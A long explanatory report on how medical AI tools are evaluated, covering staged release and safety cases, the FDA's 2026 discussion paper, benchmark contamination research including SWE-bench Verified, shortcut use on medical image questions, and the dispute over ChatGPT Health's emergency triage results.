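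The researchers estimated that detecting modest differences in rare outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients. One of them, Bilal Mateen, put the number at about 139,000 in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). The trial enrolled its 9,691 patients in about 12 weeks. At that rate, enrolling 139,000 would take more than three years, and the model being tested would probably be obsolete by the time the trial ended.

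This objection is correct, and supporters of testing in use mostly accept it. They reply that a trial should be one stage in a longer process.

### Staged release and monitoring

In a staged release, a few people use the system first, and more join only if the results are good enough, which is roughly what Penda did.

- Its quality team audited 100 cases from the first version of AI Consult and found no harmful advice.
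- Staff tested the second version extensively and tried to make it fail before any clinician used it with patients.
- Half of the clinicians received it, and Penda spent the first month correcting problems they found.
- During the later trial, an independent safety board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping.

Suppose the tool causes serious harm in one visit out of 5,000. An audit of 100 visits has about a 2% chance of including such a visit, while a trial with 4,693 patients in the tool group has about a 61% chance. Penda receives nearly half a million visits a year, so if every clinician used the tool, it would cause serious harm in nearly 100 of them. Monitoring at that scale could reveal a failure that no affordable trial would find, but only after the failure had harmed patients.

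For an incident report to reveal harm from the tool, somebody must also recognise that the tool was involved. In the 2025 study, Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports, seven in the tool group and five in the other, and concluded that the tool's advice had not caused harm in any of them. Judging by the physicians' ratings, more than 10,000 of the visits probably contained a diagnostic error. Most may have done little damage, but evidently very few errors of any kind lead to a report. A hospital should therefore also have clinicians check a random sample of the tool's answers. It could also delay giving the tool to some wards to keep a comparison group.

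Each change of model calls for new tests. A hospital can save a set of past requests, including every one that caused a known failure, and run the new version on all of them before switching. This is a good use for a benchmark, since the questions come from the hospital's own wards and the old version's results are available for comparison. The test doesn't show how staff will respond to the new version, so a few wards should try it first. The hospital also needs to know when the model has changed, which may require an agreement with the developer.

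### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of British nuclear power stations and offshore oil platforms have to write safety cases. The argument starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller, testable claims.

Suppose a hospital requires that dangerous doses get past its checks in fewer than one in 100,000 lookups. Showing this by testing the model alone would take about 300,000 answers without a dangerous error. The hospital instead adds a simple program that blocks any answer with a dose above the guideline's maximum. Its safety case for overdoses rests on three claims.

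1. The model suggests a dangerous overdose in fewer than one lookup in 1,000. The evidence is 3,000 requests from the hospital's own wards, with no dangerous answers.
2. The program misses fewer than one dangerous overdose in 100. The evidence is 300 deliberately excessive doses, all of which it blocked.
3. The program is no more likely to miss the model's errors than the errors in that test.

Multiplying 1/1,000 by 1/100 gives the required 1/100,000, after 3,300 checks instead of 300,000. (Each of the first two claims has 95% confidence, so the confidence that both are true could be as low as 90%.)

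The third claim is the easiest to get wrong. If someone enters a child's weight in pounds where the record expects kilograms, the model will suggest too high a dose and the program will calculate too high a maximum. If errors that affect both cause the program to miss one in ten of the model's dangerous answers, the rate of undetected dangerous answers rises to one in 10,000, ten times the hospital's limit. The program should therefore be tested with realistic mistakes in the patient's record. Given what happened in Kano, the second claim would be much harder to defend if a nurse reviewed the answers instead of the program.

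A safety case should also list the changes that would make it invalid, such as a model update, a new edition of the guideline or a move to a different ward. The purpose of monitoring is then to check whether the claims are still true. The people who write the case usually want the system approved, so someone independent needs to look for gaps in it.

### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, but has not yet settled what evidence a product built on a language model needs. The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released in August 2026, comes closest to answering that question.

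The FDA paper's approach resembles the fourth view in important respects. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the paper's statement that the agency would evaluate the "final user-facing device" as people will use it, not the underlying model by itself. The agency also acknowledges that such a device may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual testing of a representative sample to be practical. Developers of general models could file information about them with the FDA, but according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), this would not authorise a model for any medical use. The maker of each device would still have to show that it was safe and effective.

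Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, summarises the evidence the FDA is considering.

- **Benchmarking.** The maker tests the product's knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour and ability to handle new cases.
- **Clinical confirmation.** This could involve past patient records, standardised patient interactions, review by clinicians, a study that follows new patients, or "shadow deployment", in which the product typically runs during real care without affecting it.
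- **Monitoring after release.** The maker could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review samples of the output and watch for declining performance.

The amount of evidence required could depend on how independently the product acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A dose lookup tool only provides information, but a wrong dose can kill a patient. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this for other devices but has been reluctant to do it in practice.

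None of this is required. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out the evidence the agency expects. The FDA asks the public how large the studies should be and what they should measure, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 comments offered varied advice. Earlier draft guidance from January 2025, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, recommends that makers of AI devices plan to monitor them after release because performance can deteriorate.

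Many tools may not need the FDA's approval. The law firm Covington (2026) points out that the discussion paper does not settle which functions count as medical devices. Kenya's regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, and a tool that reads exposure limits from chemical safety sheets isn't a medical device. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA has also relaxed its oversight of tools whose recommendations clinicians can review for themselves. That policy depends on clinicians noticing bad advice, and the health workers in Kano were only slightly better than chance at this.

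## Whether scores reflect questions seen in training

The FDA lists benchmarking first among possible forms of evidence, and the best-known medical benchmarks are public. A developer who gathers training text from the web is likely to gather some of the benchmark questions too. The referees of the clinical tools study were right to worry about this contamination, but its measured effects range from nothing to nearly the whole score.

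### How test questions get into training data

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns from an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, the developer uses a smaller set of examples to teach it to answer questions and follow instructions. Test questions can end up in the training data at either stage.

The simplest route is an exact copy, such as a web page that reposts a benchmark with its answers. Developers try to remove these by deleting training text that shares a long string of words with a test question. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, list several kinds of text that can get past such a filter:

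- paraphrases of the questions;
- discussions and fragments of solutions, such as a forum thread where medical students argue about why option C is right;
- synthetic data, for example when one model writes practice questions for another and bases them on test questions;
- answers that a developer collects from an older model, which may itself have memorised the test.

Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so they have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it saw the test questions, which is sometimes easy. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment on four public base models, which have only been through pretraining. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test with their correct answers, sometimes in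 the original order and once with the original spelling mistake. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% and 0.8%.

### From memorised questions to an inflated score

Suppose a model has memorised a share c of the test and answers all of those questions correctly, and its accuracy on the rest is a. Then

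observed score = c + (1 − c)a

If c is 30% and the observed score is 90%, then a is (0.90 − 0.30)/0.70, or about 86%. The score is only four points too high because the model would have answered most of the memorised questions correctly anyway. The effect on the error rate is proportionally larger. All the errors occur on the unseen questions, so

error rate on unseen questions = observed error rate/(1 − c)

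An observed error rate of 10% therefore means an error rate on unseen questions of 14.3% if c is 30%, 20% if c is 50%, and 50% if c is 80%. As c approaches 100%, the score stops giving any information about unseen questions. For *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on public test items. It scored 97.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while the best model on the public leaderboard, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 92%.

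The formula assumes that c is known, which is rarely true. The memorised questions may be easier or harder than the others, so a may differ from the accuracy the model would have had on the whole test without memorisation. The formula also ignores that a model can fail to recall an answer it has seen, and that training on some questions may improve its answers to others.

The formula underestimates ERNIE's accuracy on the questions it didn't recite, because it assumes a perfect score on the recited ones. ERNIE scored 91.2% on GSM8K, so with c at 80.1% the formula gives an accuracy of only 56% on the remaining questions. But *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports that ERNIE scored 17.2% with every recited question marked wrong. The other questions made up 19.9% of the test, so ERNIE must have answered about 86% of them correctly, compared with about 92% of the recited ones. The 86% could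 be too high, since a question that ERNIE didn't recite may still have been in its training data.

Marking every recited question wrong is a deliberately harsh correction because it gives a model no credit for recited questions it could have worked out. Even so, the average score over 20 benchmarks fell only slightly for two of the four models, by 1.5 points for DeepSeek and 1.3 for Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base. ERNIE's average fell by 16.6 points, from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last.

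### Near-equivalents in the training data of Olmo 3

A model can also benefit from training examples that share hardly any wording with the test. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such examples in Olmo 3's training data, which its developers publish.

1. They took a 1% random sample of the pretraining text and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes altogether.
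2. A program turned each training passage and each test question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. For each test question, they selected 100 passages from the closest 0.1% in each dataset.
4. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test question. A stronger model checked the matches.

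Every question in MBPP, a set of short programming problems, had at least one near-equivalent in training data, as did 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of harder problems. Reproductions of the filters that several developers use to clean their training data each removed at most 6.5% of the near-equivalents.

Of the 0.1% of passages closest to an MBPP question, about 40% were near-equivalents, which works out to about 4 in every 10,000 training examples for each test question. The researchers then tested how this rate would affect scores on MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles. They wrote four new versions of each of 125 puzzles and substituted these 500 examples for ordinary ones in a training set of 10,000. After ten passes through the data, three models were tested on another 125 puzzles that had no near-equivalents in the training set. They scored 10 to 11 points higher than copies trained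 only on ordinary examples.

That gain may not be typical. The rate comes from MBPP, and the researchers found no near-equivalents of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. Each of the 125 puzzles had four new versions, so puzzles of this type made up 5% of the training set. Part of Olmo's gain also reflects a decline in the comparison model, whose accuracy on the held-out puzzles fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. On a different set of logic puzzles, near-equivalents barely helped, and one kind lowered scores by more than eight points.

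Whether such a gain counts as inflation depends on what else improved. A model that scores higher on puzzles it has never seen has learned something, but Spiesberger and colleagues call the learning shallow because scores on related tests mostly didn't rise. For MuSR, this evidence is weak because the related test was so hard that Olmo 3 did little better than guessing. Training on near-equivalents of MBPP questions also raised the score on HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%. The concern for a hospital is that training on exam-style dosing questions could raise a model's score on new exam questions without making it better at answering nurses' questions.

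### Measuring what exposure does

Seen and unseen questions may differ in difficulty, so comparing scores on them doesn't show how much exposure raised the score. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this problem by testing each question both seen and unseen. It uses 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four options. The right option depends on an invented fact that nobody could work out from the question.

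For each model and type of task, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model. Singh trained one on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest, so the answer to every task was in one adapter's training data but not the other's.

| Model and type of task | Accuracy without exposure | Accuracy with exposure | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
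| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 |

All four gains were statistically significant. They were almost the same when Singh reworded the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points). When Singh changed the names in the underlying data, the two largest gains shrank and the other two hardly changed, leaving all four between 2.8 and 5.6 points.

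The gains are small considering that each adapter was trained on every answer in its half 64 times. Perfect recall would have raised accuracy from 25% to 100%, so even the largest gain implies recall of only about one answer in seven. In the simple formula, c therefore has to be the share of questions whose answers the model recalls, which can be far smaller than the share in its training data. The size of the gains also partly reflects Singh's choice to run the adapters at reduced strength. The experiment shows that exposure can cause a gain and that rewording the questions may not remove it, but, as Singh acknowledges, it doesn't estimate the effect of ordinary contamination from the web.

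### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming ability, and its history shows how one score can reflect both contamination and faulty marking. It contains 500 real problems from open-source Python software. A model receives the code and a description of the problem, then writes a fix. The fix passes if it satisfies automated tests that the model can't see.

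OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed every problem. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The first was faulty marking. Engineers audited 138 of the problems and found serious flaws in the checks or the description for 82 of them (59.4%). Some checks required details that the description never mentioned. In one case, a correct repair would fail unless it included a function called "get_annotation". Other checks tested for features that nobody had asked for.

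The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Flawed problems are likely to be more common among these than in the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems, but OpenAI did not audit 362 of the 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page cites an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% for the error rate and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

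OpenAI's second reason was contamination. It used GPT-5 to test three models from different companies (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) for memorized material. All three reproduced the original human repair, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some problems. Gemini reproduced one repair, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's identifier. OpenAI published examples instead of a rate, so its findings are strong evidence of exposure but don't give a value for c.

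Flawed checks lower scores and memorised repairs raise them, so the two faults partly cancel out in the score. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 93.9%, or about 30 failures, for Claude Mythos Preview in its system card, the technical report published with the model. Even if all of these failures were among the 82 flawed problems, the model passed more than 50 that OpenAI described as extremely difficult or impossible to pass. It may have memorised the repairs or been good at guessing what the checks required.

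Anthropic looked for memorisation by having a Claude model compare each repair with the original and flag suspicious ones. It then removed the flagged problems from three versions of SWE-bench and recalculated the scores. At Anthropic's main setting, which removed 8% to 15% of the problems, the new model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points. The full lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points, so memorisation probably explains only a small part of it. Anthropic used one of its own models to audit another, but it reported that the new model may have memorised some of the harder problems.

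### Evidence that the effect can fade

Models also forget training data, but repeated exposure to benchmark questions can still raise their scores. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on data that included benchmark questions. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, as a common rule of thumb recommends, scored 52.1% on questions it had never seen, 67.6% on those it had seen four times and 95.4% on those it had seen 144 times.

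The advantage faded with further training on clean text. In a smaller model, the researchers inserted the questions fairly early, then continued training for another five times the recommended amount. By the end, even questions repeated 144 times gave no detectable benefit. In the larger OLMo-7B, four repetitions raised scores by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. Developers now commonly train models on more than ten times the recommended amount, which means that many questions seen early in pretraining may have little effect on scores. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) confirmed that the effect of contamination can fade, but found that 144 repetitions still had a statistically significant effect at the end of training.

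In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained even smaller models on up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test. Scores rose sharply with about 100 copies or more, but fell back to almost zero when they reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Differences in setup may explain why the gains survived rewording in Singh's experiment but not in this one. These models could solve hardly any of the problems without memorising them, whereas Singh used much larger models and a single invented fact per task, which stayed the same when the wording changed.

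Forgetting is less reassuring when contamination occurs in post-training, because little or no training follows. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the average score of a model with seven billion parameters rose from 42.5% to 53.3% when researchers added three copies of six benchmarks to its post-training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found near-equivalents in Olmo 3's post-training data as well as in its pretraining data.

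### Old tests and fresh equivalents

A more direct check is to write new questions that closely match the old ones and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K with 1,205 new problems, which people wrote without help from any language model. People given 15 minutes solved about four problems from either set, so the difficulty was similar.

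Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and families such as Phi and Mistral scored consistently lower. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Even the models that did worse had not simply memorised the test: Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Those models are now very old, but Anthropic got a similar result in 2026 with CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in research papers. Most of its questions and answers were in Anthropic's training data. Staff rewrote 100 of the questions so that the answers changed, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the new versions. The new questions may have been slightly easier, but if memory had helped the models much on the originals, their scores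 would probably have fallen. Anthropic also found many of the images from MMMU-Pro, another benchmark of questions with images, in its training data. It couldn't write enough equivalent questions for that benchmark, so it left the score out of its report.

The best recent evidence on medical questions also suggests that having seen questions in training raises scores modestly. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave models only the answer options from medical exam questions and asked them to write the missing question. The two best models succeeded about a quarter of the time, which suggests that they had seen many of the questions before. On average, the twelve models in this comparison were 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct than on the others. If memory accounted for that whole gap, a model that reconstructs a quarter of the questions would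 score about two points lower without it.

The true effect could be smaller, because questions that are easy to answer may also be easier to reconstruct. It could be larger, because a model may remember the answer to a question it can't reconstruct. Even two points matter at the top of the scale, since a drop from 95% to 93% means 40% more errors.

### Private and renewed tests

Keeping a test private offers some protection, because a developer can't train on questions that nobody has published. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that this blocks only one of five routes to contamination, the one by which the questions themselves reach the training data.

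- The documents on which the questions are based may be public.
- Later events may have revealed the answer. A model asked to predict which gene causes a disease may have read about its discovery.
- The questions may follow a pattern that is common in the training data.
- The model may find the answer during the test, on the web or in a file. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human repair.

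Whether it matters that a model saw the source documents in training depends on what the test is supposed to measure. A hospital wants a model to know the dosing guideline, so a test of that knowledge is still valid if the model was trained on the guideline. On a test of document reading, however, a model could recall an exposure limit from training instead of taking it from the safety sheet provided. Its answer would be marked correct, but it might still give the old limit after the sheet changed.

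Private tests also have practical drawbacks. Researchers found many of the mistakes in public benchmarks by checking the answer keys, which outsiders can't do with a private test. An evaluator testing a commercial model also usually has to send the questions to its developer. Zhang and colleagues thought developers probably wouldn't train on the questions, but kept a few in reserve. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025 at the latest, which would let others check it once it was no longer very useful as a test.

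Renewing a test regularly reduces the damage from any leak. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes private tests built from six-month batches of new research papers. A program removes or shuffles passages, and the model has to restore them. Automation makes these tests easy to renew, but putting shuffled sentences in order is a very different task from looking up a dose. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used newly generated questions about finance and machine learning. Three leading models correctly guessed a missing part of these questions much less often than they did with established benchmarks, although some of the new questions seemed to contain patterns that helped them guess.

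Each new edition may also be harder or easier than the last, so a falling score does not necessarily mean a worse model. Zhang and colleagues started with 2,108 problems and discarded nearly half, partly to match the original set. A hospital can get new questions more simply by using last month's requests from its own wards, which the model could not have seen in training unless the hospital had shared them.

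Replacing a test's questions with similar new ones would leave its other faults in place. When Zhang and colleagues mixed one new problem with four from GSM8K, people picked out the new one only 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Because the new problems resemble the old ones so closely, they probably allow any shortcuts the old ones did and leave the same skills untested. A model could get the same score on both sets and still fail when someone leaves out a detail or asks a question in an unfamiliar way.

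## Whether performance carries over to altered questions and real cases

Some kinds of question come up far more often on a ward than in a test. Nurses also ask in their own words, leave out details and add irrelevant ones. Both differences can raise a model's failure rate, but only the difference in frequency is easy to correct for.

### When the mix of cases changes

Suppose a hospital sorts its questions into types, such as adult doses, children's doses and drug interactions. If type k makes up a share s(k) of the questions, and the model fails on a fraction r(k) of them, then

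overall failure rate = sum over all types k of s(k) × r(k)

Suppose a model fails on 40% of questions about premature babies and on 1% of all others. If one test question in 1,000 is about premature babies, failures on those questions account for 0.04 percentage points of a test failure rate of about 1.04%. If one question in 20 is about premature babies in real use, such failures account for 2 points of a failure rate of 2.95%, which is almost three times as high.

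A test of 1,000 questions would give little warning of this weakness, because it would contain only one question about premature babies, and the model would have a 60% chance of answering it correctly. An evaluator would need about 90 such questions to measure a 40% failure rate to within ten percentage points. If the evaluator has enough questions of each type and has counted how often each type comes up on the wards, the formula can use the wards' proportions instead of the test's.

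This correction assumes that the model fails equally often on test questions and real requests of the same type. Write t(k) and u(k) for the shares of type k in the test and in use, and r(k) and r′(k) for the failure rates on test questions and real requests. Then

failure rate in use − failure rate on the test = sum of [u(k) − t(k)] × r(k) + sum of u(k) × [r′(k) − r(k)]

Reweighting accounts for the change in the mix of question types, u(k) − t(k), but not for the change in the failure rate within each type, r′(k) − r(k). If nurses' hurried wording raised the failure rate on ordinary questions from 1% to 3%, the overall failure rate in use would be 4.85%, and nobody could have calculated that from the original test.

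A model can also do better in practice than its benchmark score suggests. According to *Position*, a 2026 paper on clinical AI, many health AI systems that were accurate on past data failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark results brought clinical benefits. Evaluators therefore have to measure the change within each type, by altering test questions or watching people use the model.

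### Medical questions without their pictures

Removing the information that a question should depend on can reveal whether a model uses shortcuts. Researchers did this with illustrated multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several weaker models. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores don't describe current ones.

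Without the pictures, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 NEJM questions and from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 JAMA questions. The model may not be at fault, because many such questions describe the patient in words, and clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks judged that the text alone was enough for most of the JAMA questions. A hospital that wanted a model to read images would therefore learn little from a JAMA score of 87%.

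The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that they judged impossible to answer without the picture. The table shows the percentage answered correctly.

| Model | With picture | No picture | No picture, options shuffled | No picture, all four wrong options replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3 | 37.7 | 32.0 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 37.1 | 33.1 | 17.1 |
| o3 | 61.7 | 37.7 | 31.4 | 20.0 |
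| o4-mini | 58.9 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 17.1 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

With the pictures removed, GPT-5 answered 66 of the 175 questions correctly. Each question has five options, so guessing would get about 35 right, and 66 is far too many for luck. GPT-5 may have remembered some of the questions, but it may also have used base rates. One question asks only for the diagnosis and offers carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. Someone who knows which diseases a journal is likely to photograph can rule out a couple of these. Guessing among three options on every question would get 33% right, or about 58 questions, which is close enough to 66 that chance could explain the difference.

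Educated guessing is still a shortcut, because it earns marks on a picture test without using the picture. If GPT-5 would have got the same 66 questions right without the pictures, the pictures helped it with 50 of the other 109. Its accuracy on questions it couldn't guess from the text was therefore about 46%, well below its 66% on the whole set.

GPT-4o had the lowest score because it usually declined to answer, which is what a clinician would want when a picture is missing. The researchers also replaced one wrong option with "unknown". Even with that option, GPT-5 chose the diagnosis in the answer key on 75 of the 175 questions.

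Three models lost four to six points when the researchers shuffled the answer options. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models relied on the position of the answer, but the evidence is thin. The losses amount to seven to eleven questions, and two separate samples of this size would often differ by five points by chance, although using the same questions both times makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The order made no difference to o4-mini, and when the pictures were present, shuffling raised four of the five scores slightly.

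The researchers replaced one to four of the wrong options with other plausible diagnoses. Without pictures, accuracy fell to about chance when all four were replaced. The right answer was still on the list, so a model that remembered it should have kept choosing it. The fall suggests that the models had been comparing the options and that the original wrong ones were easy to dismiss. Changing a question may also make it easier in some respects. With pictures, GPT-5's score rose to 90.9%, so the new options were easier to rule out for a model that could see the picture.

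**Swapping the picture.** On another set of NEJM questions, the researchers replaced each picture with one of a disease listed as a wrong option, so that option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers attribute this to learned associations between pictures and answers. However, the new pictures came from a Google image search and may have been harder to read than the journal's own.

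The errors in two of the examples seem to have different causes. When the researchers replaced a picture of dermatomyositis with one of porphyria, four of the five models still answered dermatomyositis, which fits the shortcut explanation. When they replaced a picture of a Chiari malformation, a defect where the skull meets the spine, with one of a brain aneurysm, all five models answered Paget disease, which was neither the old answer nor the new one, so they had probably misread the picture.

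The researchers also had models write reports on chest X-rays. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-5 and o3 on all five measures of report quality, although both had clearly beaten it on the picture questions. The measures compare each report with an existing one, so they may partly reward similar wording.

The researchers also audited the models' explanations and found correct answers justified by features that weren't in the picture. If a technician's photograph of a solvent's safety sheet fails to upload, the model should say so. A model that behaved as GPT-5 did in this test might instead give a typical exposure limit for that kind of solvent, which could look reasonable. But the researchers instructed the models to pick one of the options, and models may be more likely to say that an image is missing when a question has no options. The effect of such instructions became the main point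 of dispute over a study of medical emergencies.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions from the public, on January 7, 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested how well it told people how urgently they needed care. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with test results or other measurements and one without, which made 60 written cases. Each case had 16 variants that differed in the patient's race and sex, in whether there was an obstacle to getting care, and in whether an "anchoring" remark was present, such as a relative playing down the symptoms. The chatbot gave 960 answers in all, and had to choose one of four letters each time:

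- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Three physicians set the correct answers using clinical guidelines. They chose a single category for half of the cases and accepted either of two neighbouring categories for the rest. Among the cases with a single correct category, ChatGPT Health was right for 93% of those in category B and 77% of those in C, but for only 35% of those where the patient could stay at home and 48% of the emergencies. It rated the other 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were.

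That 52% is 33 of 64 answers, and the supplement to the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues shows that all 64 were about just two scenarios. One was a worsening asthma attack, which ChatGPT Health under-triaged (rated as less urgent than it was) in 28 of 32 answers. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, which it under-triaged in five of 32. After a referee asked about the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers about these four.

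The overall failure rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of emergencies. It is 17% when all six are weighted equally, but would be about 4% if asthma attacks like this one made up 5% of real emergencies and the rest resembled the textbook cases. Nobody knows the mix of emergencies that people describe to the chatbot, so none of these percentages is an estimate of its failure rate in use. Still, the asthma failures seem unlikely to be due to chance, because the chatbot's explanations cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, although the researchers considered the readings a warning of respiratory failure.

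Some of the alterations had large effects:

- When people could safely stay at home, the chatbot's advice was right 66% of the time if the message included measurements or test results, but only 5% of the time if it didn't.
- In borderline cases, anchoring remarks raised the share of answers that shifted from the usual one from 3.3% to 13.3%. About half of all the shifts were towards less urgent care.
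- When a patient described suicidal thoughts and a method, a message about crisis support appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with them.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race, sex or obstacles to care, but their study was too small to rule out an effect large enough to matter. One referee pointed out that the 960 tests were not really separate, because the variants hardly changed the answer. The referees also objected that real patients don't write like the test prompts or ask for a letter. The researchers replied that the cases were clear and complete, so the chatbot was unlikely to do better with real patients' messages.

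The chatbot's stated confidence averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for incorrect ones, and within a given case it did not predict which answers were right. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports a similar problem with longer messages (median 564 words). The chatbots under-triaged 23 psychiatric emergencies, with high confidence every time, but they expressed high confidence in 95.6% of all their ratings.

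OpenAI says ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that people will still use it to decide where to go for care. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told Healthcare Brew that such tools meet a real need because many people have limited access to healthcare.

### How much the answer format matters

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the most detailed reply in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They suspected that the instructions had caused many of the errors, since the original prompts required the chatbot to answer with a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

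In an initial experiment, they described an asthma attack to five models and changed only the form of the answer. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in four of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. With the same change, Gemini 3 Flash went from six to 25 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from none to 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Three of the five models would therefore have looked dangerous on this case if they had been tested only with multiple choice.

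The researchers then gave the original 60 cases to six models, using one version of each instead of all 16. They also rewrote the cases as a patient might describe them, without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the new versions, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or urgency. Two language models converted each free-text answer into a letter. The last column covers the four versions of the asthma and ketoacidosis scenarios.

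| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time free text produced more apparent failures. When the cases were in patients' words, the judges had converted every free-text answer that counted as under-triage to C (24 to 48 hours). In most of them, the model had told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department under certain conditions. For ketoacidosis without test results, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketone levels immediately, get medical care that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or couldn't be checked. The scale has no letter for "today",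 so the judges had to choose between "24 to 48 hours" and "now".

About 60% of all the free-text answers to the rewritten cases made the advice depend on information the model hadn't been given, and 37% included a question for the patient. In a real conversation, the patient could reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that neither format tests triage as people practise it, and recommend conversations with scripted replies. They also acknowledge that the experiment can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it, because the models produced a separate answer for each format.

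The reply makes the 52% hard to interpret, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models, and Ramaswamy and colleagues' log lists a smaller one, GPT-5 mini, as the basis of ChatGPT Health. The asthma case without measurements also produced under-triage in every format. One physician who reviewed some of the answers thought the emergency department was not the only defensible choice for that patient, but three others had reached a different answer using guidelines.

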